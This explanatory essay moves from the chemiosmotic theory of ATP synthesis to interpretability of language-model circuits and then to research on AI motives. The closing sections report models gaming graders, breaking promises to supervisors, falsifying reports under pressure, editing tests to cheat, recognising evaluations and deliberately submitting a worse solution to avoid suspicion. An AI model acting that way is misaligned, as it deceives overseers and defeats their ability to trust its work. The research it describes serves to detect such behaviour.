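Three years later Hiroyuki Noji, Ryohei Yasuda, Masasuke Yoshida and Kazuhiko Kinosita watched it turn. They fixed single F1 heads to a glass surface and attached a fluorescent filament of actin, a muscle protein, to each shaft. When they added ATP, some filaments began to rotate under the microscope, a few of them for more than a hundred turns. They always turned in the same direction, whereas random jostling by the surrounding water would have pushed them both ways.

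The paper's title was "Direct observation of the rotation of F1-ATPase", but the researchers had observed a filament attached to the enzyme's shaft. The enzyme is about a hundredth of a micrometre across, too small to see in such a microscope, so they inferred from the filament's movement that the shaft was turning. That inference is so short and safe that hardly anyone would object to the word "direct". A bigger limitation was that the enzyme was running backwards, splitting ATP to turn the shaft. In 2004 Hiroyasu Itoh and colleagues attached a magnetic bead to the shaft, turned it the other way with magnets and detected newly made ATP. This tested whether rotation was enough to make ATP, much as the acid bath had for the proton difference.

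The way protons turn the shaft also explains the figure of 2.67 protons per ATP. The part of the enzyme in the membrane contains a ring of identical subunits, eight in mammals, and each carries one proton per turn. A full turn makes three ATP, one at each site, so each ATP takes 8/3 protons. Chloroplasts have a ring of fourteen, so they use 14/3, or 4.67. If the protons were ingredients in the reaction, as in Mitchell's mechanism, it would be hard to explain a fractional number per ATP.

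Eight steps do not divide evenly among three sites, so part of the enzyme must flex. *Mechanisms of C-Ring Protonation and Flexible F1-Fo Coupling* describes images of the enzyme from a single-celled alga, sorted into 13 rotational positions. The head turns with the shaft for roughly the first 30° of each 120° step, which makes the connection between the two flexible.

### The Q cycle

Mitchell got one detailed mechanism largely right. In 1975 he proposed that half of the electrons passing through Complex III cycle back through it. This explained why the complex releases four protons per pair of electrons, twice as many as a simple loop would, and why some of its electron carriers behaved in ways that a straight chain could not account for.

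The carrier here is coenzyme Q, which biochemists shorten to Q. With two hydrogen atoms attached it is QH₂.

1. A QH₂ near the outside of the membrane releases its two protons there. One of its electrons continues along the chain, and the other goes back across the membrane to a Q near the inside.
2. A second QH₂ does the same. The Q near the inside now has two electrons, picks up two protons from the inside and becomes QH₂ again.

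In total, the complex has used two QH₂ and regenerated one. It has passed two electrons along the chain and released four protons.

Crofts at first disagreed with Mitchell, because his measurements of how fast electrons moved in photosynthetic bacteria seemed to contradict the cycle as Mitchell had formulated it. Mitchell suggested that an electron might be held up at a particular iron-sulfur centre, and Crofts's own experiments later showed that this centre was crucial. The resulting version of the cycle was close to one Mitchell had discussed in 1976, and Crofts considered it well established by 1992.

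The Q cycle is a direct mechanism, so Mitchell's principle was correct for complex III, but he was wrong to expect it to hold everywhere. Wikström and Springett (2020), in *Thermodynamic efficiency, reversibility, and degree of coupling in energy conservation*, describe the three proton-pumping complexes as working in fundamentally different ways, although each converts about 80–90% of the available energy.

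The experiments that convinced biochemists could not settle any of these questions. Racker and Stoeckenius's vesicles would have made ATP whether the enzyme needed two protons or three, and whether the protons reacted with phosphate or turned a shaft. A biochemist in 1978 could therefore be nearly certain that protons link the chain to ATP synthase and still have little reason to trust Mitchell about the oxidase. Mitchell had been right when almost the whole field disagreed with him, which was a reason to take his other ideas seriously but not evidence for them. Those ideas had to be tested separately, and most of them turned out to be wrong.

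### Through the water or along the membrane?

At the physiological level, the protons' route through the water is also in dispute. Many researchers now think that some protons travel along the membrane surface from pump to enzyme without first mixing with the water. This idea, called localised coupling, is partly a return to Williams's 1961 proposal, although he thought the protons stayed inside the membrane.

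The main reason to suspect it in mitochondria is that the force measured in the water looks slightly too small to make ATP. Silverstein puts the energy needed to make ATP inside the mitochondrion at 12.3 kilocalories per mole. With 2.67 protons per ATP, that requires a force of about 200 mV. Published voltages average 159 mV. Older measurements gave a pH difference of 0.85 to 1.1 units, which would bring the total above 200 mV. But sensors attached to the proteins have recently measured a difference of only 0.07 to 0.32 units at ATP synthase, which would bring the total to between 163 and 179 mV.

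A gap of 21 to 37 mV matters, because no enzyme can make ATP with too little energy. But the voltage is uncertain by 16 mV and the energy requirement by about 13 mV, so the gap would nearly disappear if both errors narrowed it. The problem is more serious at lower voltages. *Is localized chemiosmosis necessary in mitochondria?* calculates that the surface would need an extra pH difference of 1.1 units at 123 mV, but only 0.2 at 180 mV.

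The sensors also showed that the pH difference varies along the membrane. It was about 0.85 units near the pumps, on the flat parts of the inner membrane's folds. It was only 0.13 at the sharply curved edges, where ATP synthase sits, which is less than the uncertainty of the readings. That makes sense if the enzyme uses up protons faster than they can spread. The review *Cristae* (2026) still describes a steep pH gradient specifically around ATP synthase.

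Toth, Meyrat and colleagues, in *Kinetic coupling of the respiratory chain with ATP synthase*, made similar measurements in yeast. They found no significant pH difference across the inner membrane and concluded that proton gradients do not drive ATP production there. They think the pumps and the enzyme work together because the two are so close. But the pH difference is only the smaller part of the proton-motive force in mitochondria. Without it, the voltage would still pull protons through the enzyme, so this result is weaker evidence against Mitchell than it sounds.

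Bacteria that live in very alkaline water provide a stronger argument. They keep their insides less alkaline than the water, so the pH difference pushes protons out of the cell, when they need to flow in to make ATP. A difference of two pH units would take 120 mV off the voltage across the membrane. Yet *Bacillus pseudofirmus* still doubles every 30 to 40 minutes at pH 10.6, and researchers have found bacteria of this kind making ATP when the proton-motive force between the water outside and inside the cell was apparently too small.

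In March 2026 Flegel, Variyam and colleagues reported a more direct test in *ATP synthase activity boosts membrane proton acceptance and lateral diffusion*. They made vesicles containing ATP synthase and anchored to the membrane a dye that releases a proton when light hits it. The dye's fluorescence showed how quickly the protons left it. The protons left faster only when the enzyme was making ATP. The researchers compared this dye with one dissolved in the water nearby and concluded that the protons the enzyme used had travelled along the membrane surface without mixing with the surrounding water.

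This is good evidence that the surface route exists and that a working enzyme uses it. It does not show how much of a mitochondrion's ATP depends on that route, because the experimenters had put the source of protons on the vesicle membrane. That placement is at least realistic, since recent structures of the pumps suggest, according to Silverstein, that they too release their protons at the surface.

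Supporters of localised coupling disagree about what keeps the protons at the membrane surface. Silverstein favours an energy barrier that slows their escape into the water. James Lee proposes that the membrane acts like a capacitor and holds a dense layer of protons at its surface, where the pH would be about 2. Lee accepts that this would supply more energy than electron transport provides, in violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Silverstein found measured surface pH values between 4.5 and 6.5, and argues that Lee greatly underestimates how readily other positive ions replace the protons. With more plausible figures, the number of extra protons at the surface falls by a factor of about 50 million. Lee's version has very little support, but its problems are not evidence against an energy barrier.

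If localised coupling turns out to be important, biochemists will also have to correct Mitchell's account at the physiological level, because he described the proton circuit as running through the water. They would still keep the closed membrane, the pumps and the enzyme driven by returning protons.

### Outright rejections

A few authors reject the proton circuit altogether. The best known alternative is "murburn", from K. M. Manoj and colleagues. In their account, the electron transport chain produces reactive forms of oxygen, and these join phosphate to ADP without ATP synthase. *Murburn Bioenergetics and “Origins–Sustenance–Termination–Evolution of Life”* (2025) argues that the conventional explanation needs an implausible amount of coordination between separate proteins.

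One of their objections is that a mitochondrion contains hardly any free protons, which is true. Silva calculates about 17 at pH 7 in a mitochondrion of typical size. But water and buffers release new protons as soon as the pumps remove the old ones, so the number present at any moment does not limit how many can flow. Manoj also argued that pumping would take more energy than the chain has. Silva counts eight protons pumped at 200 mV, which takes 37 of the 52 kilocalories available per mole of electron pairs. Pumping ten would take 46.

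The positive evidence for murburn is very weak. Its proponents added potassium superoxide, a source of reactive oxygen, to a solution of ADP and phosphate. After five minutes they detected about one ATP for every 200,000 molecules of ADP. The ADP was about 4,000 times as concentrated as in a cell, and Silva points out that they had not run a control without phosphate. Murburn also cannot explain how vesicles make ATP from an imposed proton difference, or how organisms that live without oxygen make ATP using electron transport.

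Sunil Nath objected that the chemiosmotic theory breaks a basic law of electrostatics. He calculated that the protons would give a mitochondrion a potential of 8.6 million volts. Silva replies that the calculation put the protons on the wrong side of the membrane and omitted the negative charges they leave behind. With the protons on the correct side and the negative charges included, the calculation no longer gives an absurd voltage.

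Eisenberg (2025), in *Current Flow in Nerves and Mitochondria*, also wants to replace the theory, but with one that keeps the proton-motive force and adds the laws of electric circuits. He writes that, as far as he can tell, the chemiosmotic theory does not mention electrical current. But Mitchell's Nobel lecture describes a proton current flowing round a circuit, and he coined the word "proticity" for it by analogy with electricity. Eisenberg has a better case when he says biochemists rarely analyse this circuit with the equations physiologists use for nerves. Using those equations could improve the theory's predictions while keeping protons central to it.

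## Claims about features and circuits in language models

Like Mitchell's theory, claims about the internals of AI models have parts that need separate evidence. One of the best-studied claims is that a language model can answer a two-step question by first forming an intermediate fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might do something similar, or its training might have linked Dallas directly to Austin.

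### From Dallas to Austin

To avoid neurons that mix several concepts, the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP parts of the model. It has 30 million features, and only a small share are active on any one text. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

They then worked backwards from "Austin" to find which features had contributed to it. They kept the attention part as it was on that text, so the contribution of one feature to another was a simple product:

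contribution of A to B = activation of A × effect on B of one unit of A

For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the Texas feature contributes 2. The researchers drew these contributions as arrows, removed the weak ones and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. Arrows led from a Dallas group to a Texas group. Arrows from the Texas group and a "capital" group then led to features that promote "Austin". Another arrow led directly from the Dallas group to the "Austin" features.

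The diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers then changed the activations in Claude itself. They suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features that promote capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.

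They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features where the Texas group had been. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence for the middle step. The text still contained "Dallas", so a direct link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain the new answer. A loose association with California might just as easily have produced Los Angeles. The researchers also expected a particular word beforehand, so very few outcomes would have counted as a success.

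The suppression experiments are weaker evidence because multiplying a feature's activation by a negative number does more than remove the feature, and may push the model's activations to values they never reach without intervention. Swaps in which the new features did not represent a US state also needed stronger interventions.

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the two-step route and the direct one operate in parallel. Their swap established that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much of the model's preference for Austin normally comes through them.

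### What the diagram leaves out

The largest omission is attention, which moves information from one word to another. The diagram takes the attention pattern as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to "Dallas" when it was about to answer. The researchers also add an error term wherever the imitation differs from Claude, and nobody can interpret those terms.

The experimental method guaranteed some of the agreement between the diagram and the results. The researchers held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on other features before that layer had to match the predicted direct effects. They therefore gave most weight to the model's final answer, where agreement was not guaranteed.

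Cross-layer transcoders can also get the number of steps wrong. Researchers built a small network by hand that computes its output in two steps. A transcoder trained on it reproduced every output but connected the input directly to the result. Such an error would hide a middle step rather than invent one, so it does not cast doubt on the Texas finding, but it does make the direct arrow from Dallas to Austin less trustworthy.

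Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The Dallas case is therefore good evidence that such a route exists, but it does not show how common such routes are.

### The same route in other models

Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worked together to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, an online reference on neural network internals. Two studies from 2026 are directly relevant to the capitals question.

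In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that contributed strongly. They picked out by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues. The match is not very surprising, because they chose the 23 already knowing what they hoped to find, so the interventions matter more. Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

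They also took a single neuron from the group for saying a capital and varied its strength across 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, this alone changed the answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the model finds the state first and this neuron helps turn it into its capital. But the question also contains the word "state", which might make a state's name the natural second choice anyway.

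In the second study, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested more questions on a smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. They wrote 100 two-step questions, half with a US state as the middle fact and half with a country. They had another language model, GPT-5 mini, sort the features into groups, which can take a person an hour or two per diagram. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle fact in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the diagram, and in the third the diagram contained none.

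GPT-5 mini was given each question and Gemma's most likely answers, so it could have guessed the middle fact from those. And a Texas feature might be active in any text that mentions Dallas, whether or not the model uses it. Patel and colleagues therefore changed the groups they had found. Setting the middle group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised the probability. Doubling also helped on questions that Gemma had got wrong, which suggests that some of its mistakes come from a middle fact that is present but too weak. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier work that found another cause for some two-step errors, which is that the model found the middle fact in a layer too late for any later layer to do the second step.

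*ADAG* (2026), a companion paper to the neuron study, automates the descriptions and applies them to the capitals questions again. But when Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already found.

The evidence now covers one prompt in one model and about 150 questions in two more models, with interventions in all three. It supports the claim that a middle fact helps to produce the answer, but not the stronger claim that the model always reasons this way, since the direct route may also contribute. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Capitals are also an easy case because everyone knows what the middle fact should be, whereas we seldom know what to expect when testing a claim about a model's motives.

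### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Lindsey and colleagues used learned features because of superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts in a list of activations than the list has numbers. The hypothesis took its present form in 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress a set of inputs into fewer numbers and then recover the inputs. When most inputs were usually zero, the networks gave them overlapping directions, like the three arrows in the earlier toy model.

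Packing works much better in long lists. In Llama 3.1 8B, the running total for each fragment of text has 4,096 numbers. Two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.5 for the three arrows. If *k* other features are active at full strength, the false reading they produce on a given feature is roughly

√(*k* / 4096)

With 40 features active, the noise is 0.10, a tenth of the reading from a feature that is present. With 400 it is 0.31, and with 4,096 it is 1, so nobody could tell a real feature from the noise. A model could therefore use many more than 4,096 directions, as long as few are active at once.

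This arithmetic shows that packing is possible, and the model's architecture makes some packing likely. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and each neuron adds its own direction to the same 4,096-dimensional vector. If even a third of the neurons in one layer stood for different things, those things would outnumber the dimensions.

Whether the neurons themselves are hopelessly mixed is another matter. Arora and colleagues tested this with subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" should lead to "are" and not "is". They kept the neurons that contributed most, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

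faithfulness = (kept neurons − all averaged) / (full model − all averaged)

A score of 1 means the kept neurons do as well as the whole model. About 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons came close to that score. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, needed about as many features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because researchers measured them after the layer had mixed their outputs into the running total, where a circuit needs about 100 times as many units.

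Arora and colleagues have therefore weakened one argument for learned features, but their result is compatible with superposition in the running total. Their neurons also didn't all match the concepts they were grouped under. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'". Lecomte, Thaman, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so a shortage of neurons is not the only cause.

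The learned features are weaker support for the hypothesis than they seem. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are rarely active and lie along directions. The method returns a dictionary of such features whether or not the model uses them.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

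In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to AI models. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any method that explains how it performs a task must be giving a false explanation.

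Many methods fail this test. In one case from the paper, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a sparse autoencoder trained on those activations might find a feature that is active mostly in texts about football. That pattern would come from the texts, because the network has not been trained. A feature that is easy to label is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it.

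*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also contains an experiment with BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers trained probes to tell from each layer's activations whether a film review was positive. They used 1,000 sentences, and repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The chance of a result this good from a random network is estimated as

p = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) / (number of copies + 1)

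With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. Every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers came closer. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

BERT does have information about whether a review is positive. The words of the review carry that information, a random network passes much of it on, and the probe learns to use it. Researchers therefore have to compare a probe's accuracy on a trained model with its accuracy on a random network before they credit the training.

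This objection applies much less to the capitals result. An untrained network cannot name Austin, and there is no reason to expect that changing a few of its activations would make it say "Sacramento". A more relevant baseline would be the same trained model with unrelated features activated just as strongly. Patel and colleagues compared their groups with random ones only to check the labels. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 22% of the time for random groups, 67% for groups made by people and 83% for automatic groups drawn from the 100 most influential features.

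### Many explanations for one small network

A method can pass the random-network test and still leave several possible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem, called identifiability, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

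There is more than one way to compute XOR. One can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or one can check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and accept either:

| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

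The two methods always give the same answer, but the middle steps differ, and the middle steps are what a mechanistic claim is about.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They found many that made no errors, and for each one they found several interpretations of what its neurons computed. Then they started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed every such test, each in several different places in the network.

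This is a problem for the capitals claim, because the California swap is the same kind of test. Its result is good evidence against an explanation based on the direct link alone, but another account of the middle step might also fit the result.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) found a more general difficulty. To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs a translation from activations into the algorithm's steps. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network, including a random one. The translation can be a lookup table that maps each pattern of activations to whatever value the algorithm requires, so the translation does the computing. The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as directions, but the researcher is then assuming that the model stores its information in that simple form.

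XOR may be an unfair example because it has only four possible inputs, so few experiments could tell two algorithms apart. A language model accepts any text, and more varied tests should eliminate more explanations. But a language model also has vastly more parts in which a false match could turn up, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

Several explanations can also be true together. Networks often contain spare routes to the same output, and when researchers disable one part, others may compensate. A part can therefore fail a necessity test even though it was producing the output before it was disabled. In Claude, the two-step route and the direct one would both belong in a complete explanation. Accepting both explanations resolves disagreements about redundant routes, but not disagreements between conflicting readings of the same neurons.

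Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it might be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. That seems right for steering a model on familiar prompts. This standard is less reassuring for safety, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every prompt so far may give different ones on the next.

Another suggestion is to prefer explanations with virtues such as simplicity, an idea Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed in other work. Scientists often do this, but it does not always leave only one explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers keep only those that are both accurate and as small as possible.

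### Standards of proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must concern the model itself, not the software around it. It must refer to things that exist in the model, not convenient fictions. It must give a chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps, and it must be possible to refute. They also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness is too weak a standard because all the perfect circuits for XOR met it.

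The philosopher Harding proposes three tests for whether activations represent something. The activations must carry the information, the model must use that information, and changing it must be able to make the model mistaken. The Texas features do well on these tests. They are active when the question concerns a city in Texas, suppressing them changes the answer, and replacing them with California features makes the model answer as if Dallas were in California.

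The circuit as a whole does not meet the condition about gaps, because the diagram leaves attention unexplained and contains error terms. By this standard, researchers have good evidence that the model represents Texas, but their explanation of how it gets from Dallas to Austin is incomplete.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains a real explanation for researchers to find. The identifiability results do not refute that, but they make it harder to know when someone has found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system would need a far more exact one.

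Sharkey and colleagues put more weight on prediction. They divide the work into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. In their view, someone understands a network to the extent that they can predict its behaviour. This standard is useful because it favours forecasts about new cases. Predicting the answer "Sacramento" before the swap is such a forecast, while labelling a feature "Texas" after seeing the answer "Austin" predicts very little.

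*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions their explanation is meant to answer, its average error on those questions, how uncertain that figure is, and how a random or otherwise uninformative network scores on the same test. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is fair, since a diagram that only suggests a hypothesis does not need to prove it.

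The capitals claim could meet most of these demands without new methods. There are 2,450 ways to replace one of the 50 states with another, and the claim predicts a particular capital for each. If the direct link were the only route, changing the state features should not change the answer. Researchers could publish the share of swaps that gave the predicted capital, alongside the share for unrelated features of equal strength. A high share for the state features and a low one for the unrelated features would show that the middle step works across the 50 states, but not that these features are the only place where the model represents the state.

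## Claims about what a model is trying to do

Unlike the capitals claim, a claim about a model's motives can't be checked against a known answer. A model that tells the truth may have learned to be honest or learned that honest answers get good scores. The two look the same as long as honest answers get good scores, but the difference matters when the scoring is poor or stops.

Evaluators now have some experimental evidence for two claims of this kind. The first is that some models are reward-seeking, meaning they try to satisfy whatever grades them, even when users or developers want something else. The second is that models show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are being tested, whether or not they say so. A model could recognise a test without acting on it, so evidence of awareness is not by itself evidence of a motive.

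### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Developers train most current models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a program, such as a set of tests that code has to pass.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to separate the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of one RL run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

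The easiest way to change a model's belief about what a grader prefers is to state the preference in the prompt, but capable models tend to treat this as a sign of a test. When a prompt described a grader and a user who wanted different styles of code, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote in the user's preferred style. The researchers therefore trained the models on invented memos, news articles and academic papers that described what a particular party rewards or prefers, with about 4,600 documents for each party. None of the documents described how an AI model behaves, because the models could then have simply copied that behavior.

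Describing only one party did not work. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law requires a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to obey EU law, and it adopted the style. So in the final design the documents always set two parties against each other, and a second copy of the model gets the same conflict in reverse. If the choice is between single and double quotation marks, then

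gap = (single quotes when the grader wants single and the developer double) − (single quotes when the grader wants double and the developer single)

where each term is the share of runs. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader and a negative one that it sided with the developer. A model that ignored both would score about zero.

Quotation marks were one of three style choices with no right answer. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the earliest and latest versions of o3, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

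Højmark and colleagues then replaced style with honesty. In this test the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, and it cannot finish its task without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
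| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise are roughly twice as high in the left-hand column as in the right for the early version, and nearly 70 times as high for the late version. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

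The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after being told that its grader rewards broken promises, but it had done so about as often before it had seen any documents, so telling it this seems to have had little effect. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended on the grader in both columns.

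### Does the gap measure a motive?

The researchers checked their method by planting a different motive in each of three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap pointed to the party each copy had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the gap for the copy trained to please users pointed slightly towards the grader.

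Højmark and colleagues blame that copy rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. This is plausible, but nobody knows what the copy really favoured, so it is hard to tell whether the training or the measurement failed. The training did move the gap towards users, which makes changes in the gap more trustworthy than its sign. This makes the o3 result more credible, because that result is about a change.

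A better check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

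Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations of the o3 result and found that none accounted for the change, including that later versions might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Either of these should also have widened the gaps between the other parties, but those gaps hardly widened.

RL might make a model better at remembering facts about graders in particular, and this narrower version of the memory explanation is harder to dismiss. In one of the published transcripts, the late version recalls that the grader likes single quotes but not that the leadership wants double quotes, so it did not choose between the two preferences. In another, it recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, works out that the grader would fail an honest refusal, and breaks its promise, which looks much more like a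 choice. The paper labels its transcripts as cherry-picked, so they show that both things happen but not how often. It would help to know which party the model followed in all the runs where it recalled what both wanted.

Training on the documents might also have changed more than the copies' beliefs. The researchers trained each copy on about 20 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of invented text and did not compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. Tedeschi's electrode raised a similar problem, because it may have damaged the mitochondria it was measuring. But the early and late versions were trained on the same documents, so damage could explain the result only if it depended on the stage of training.

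Even if the gap is real, it doesn't fully establish the motive. A model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being changed, and the definition is meant to cover both. The definition also requires that the model represent its grader internally, but the experiment measures only behaviour. It can show that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but not which activations encode those beliefs.

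All the o3 evidence comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of RL. Perhaps its training did not produce reward-seeking, which would mean that RL does not always do so.

Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their own recipe to work, however, so they had warned that finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the model had not absorbed the documents. That explanation could account for any negative result, just as the claim that a compound was unstable could account for any number of failed extractions. A fair replication therefore needs a positive control. The experimenter would plant a preference for the grader in the same model and show that the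 method finds it before drawing conclusions from a failure to find one elsewhere.

There is good evidence that the late o3 acted on what it had learned about its grader, and that it did so more than the early o3. The evidence for a general drive that would also guide the model through a week of unsupervised research is much weaker, because most of the tests were short programming tasks.

### Why training might favour it

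A trend in one run is more convincing if there is a reason to expect it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports checks of it on several RL set-ups.

The basic idea of selection is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts score 0.7 on average while the others score 0.5. If training copied attempts in proportion to their scores, the share in the next round would be

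(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 26%

Real RL adjusts weights and does not copy attempts, so this is only a rough picture.

The trait need not have caused the higher score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is about traits that the reward does not target but that training selects anyway. It tracks them with the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change. The part of the equation that describes selection is

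change in the average trait = covariance of trait and score / average score

and it gives the same six-point rise for the example above. A covariance says only that the trait and the score go together. If long chains of reasoning score well and also happen to mention graders more often, talk of graders will spread whether or not it helps.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 training attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 500 environments, each local trick has only 20 chances to earn reward, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000.

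*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives the same result more precisely. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between taking over and failing to is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so multiplying the diversity by a roughly fixed factor offsets each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start.

The weak point of the argument is that working out what the user wants is also useful in every environment, so diversity should favour honest effort over local tricks too. Diversity gives reward-seeking an advantage over honest effort only where the grader rewards something the user did not want or is easier to predict than the user. Where the grader and the user agree, training rewards both strategies equally, and whichever was more common at the start may stay ahead.

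The o3 run cannot test the prediction, because the amount of training grew along with everything else. Researchers could train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one in a few environments and one in many, then give both the contrasting documents. If the gap in the grader's favour were no larger in the copy trained in many environments, that would be evidence against the prediction.

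### Recognising a test

Most claims about evaluation awareness begin with what a model writes. Current models usually reason in text before they answer, and this chain of thought sometimes mentions a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asks late o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers "4". They also cite an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) in which Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

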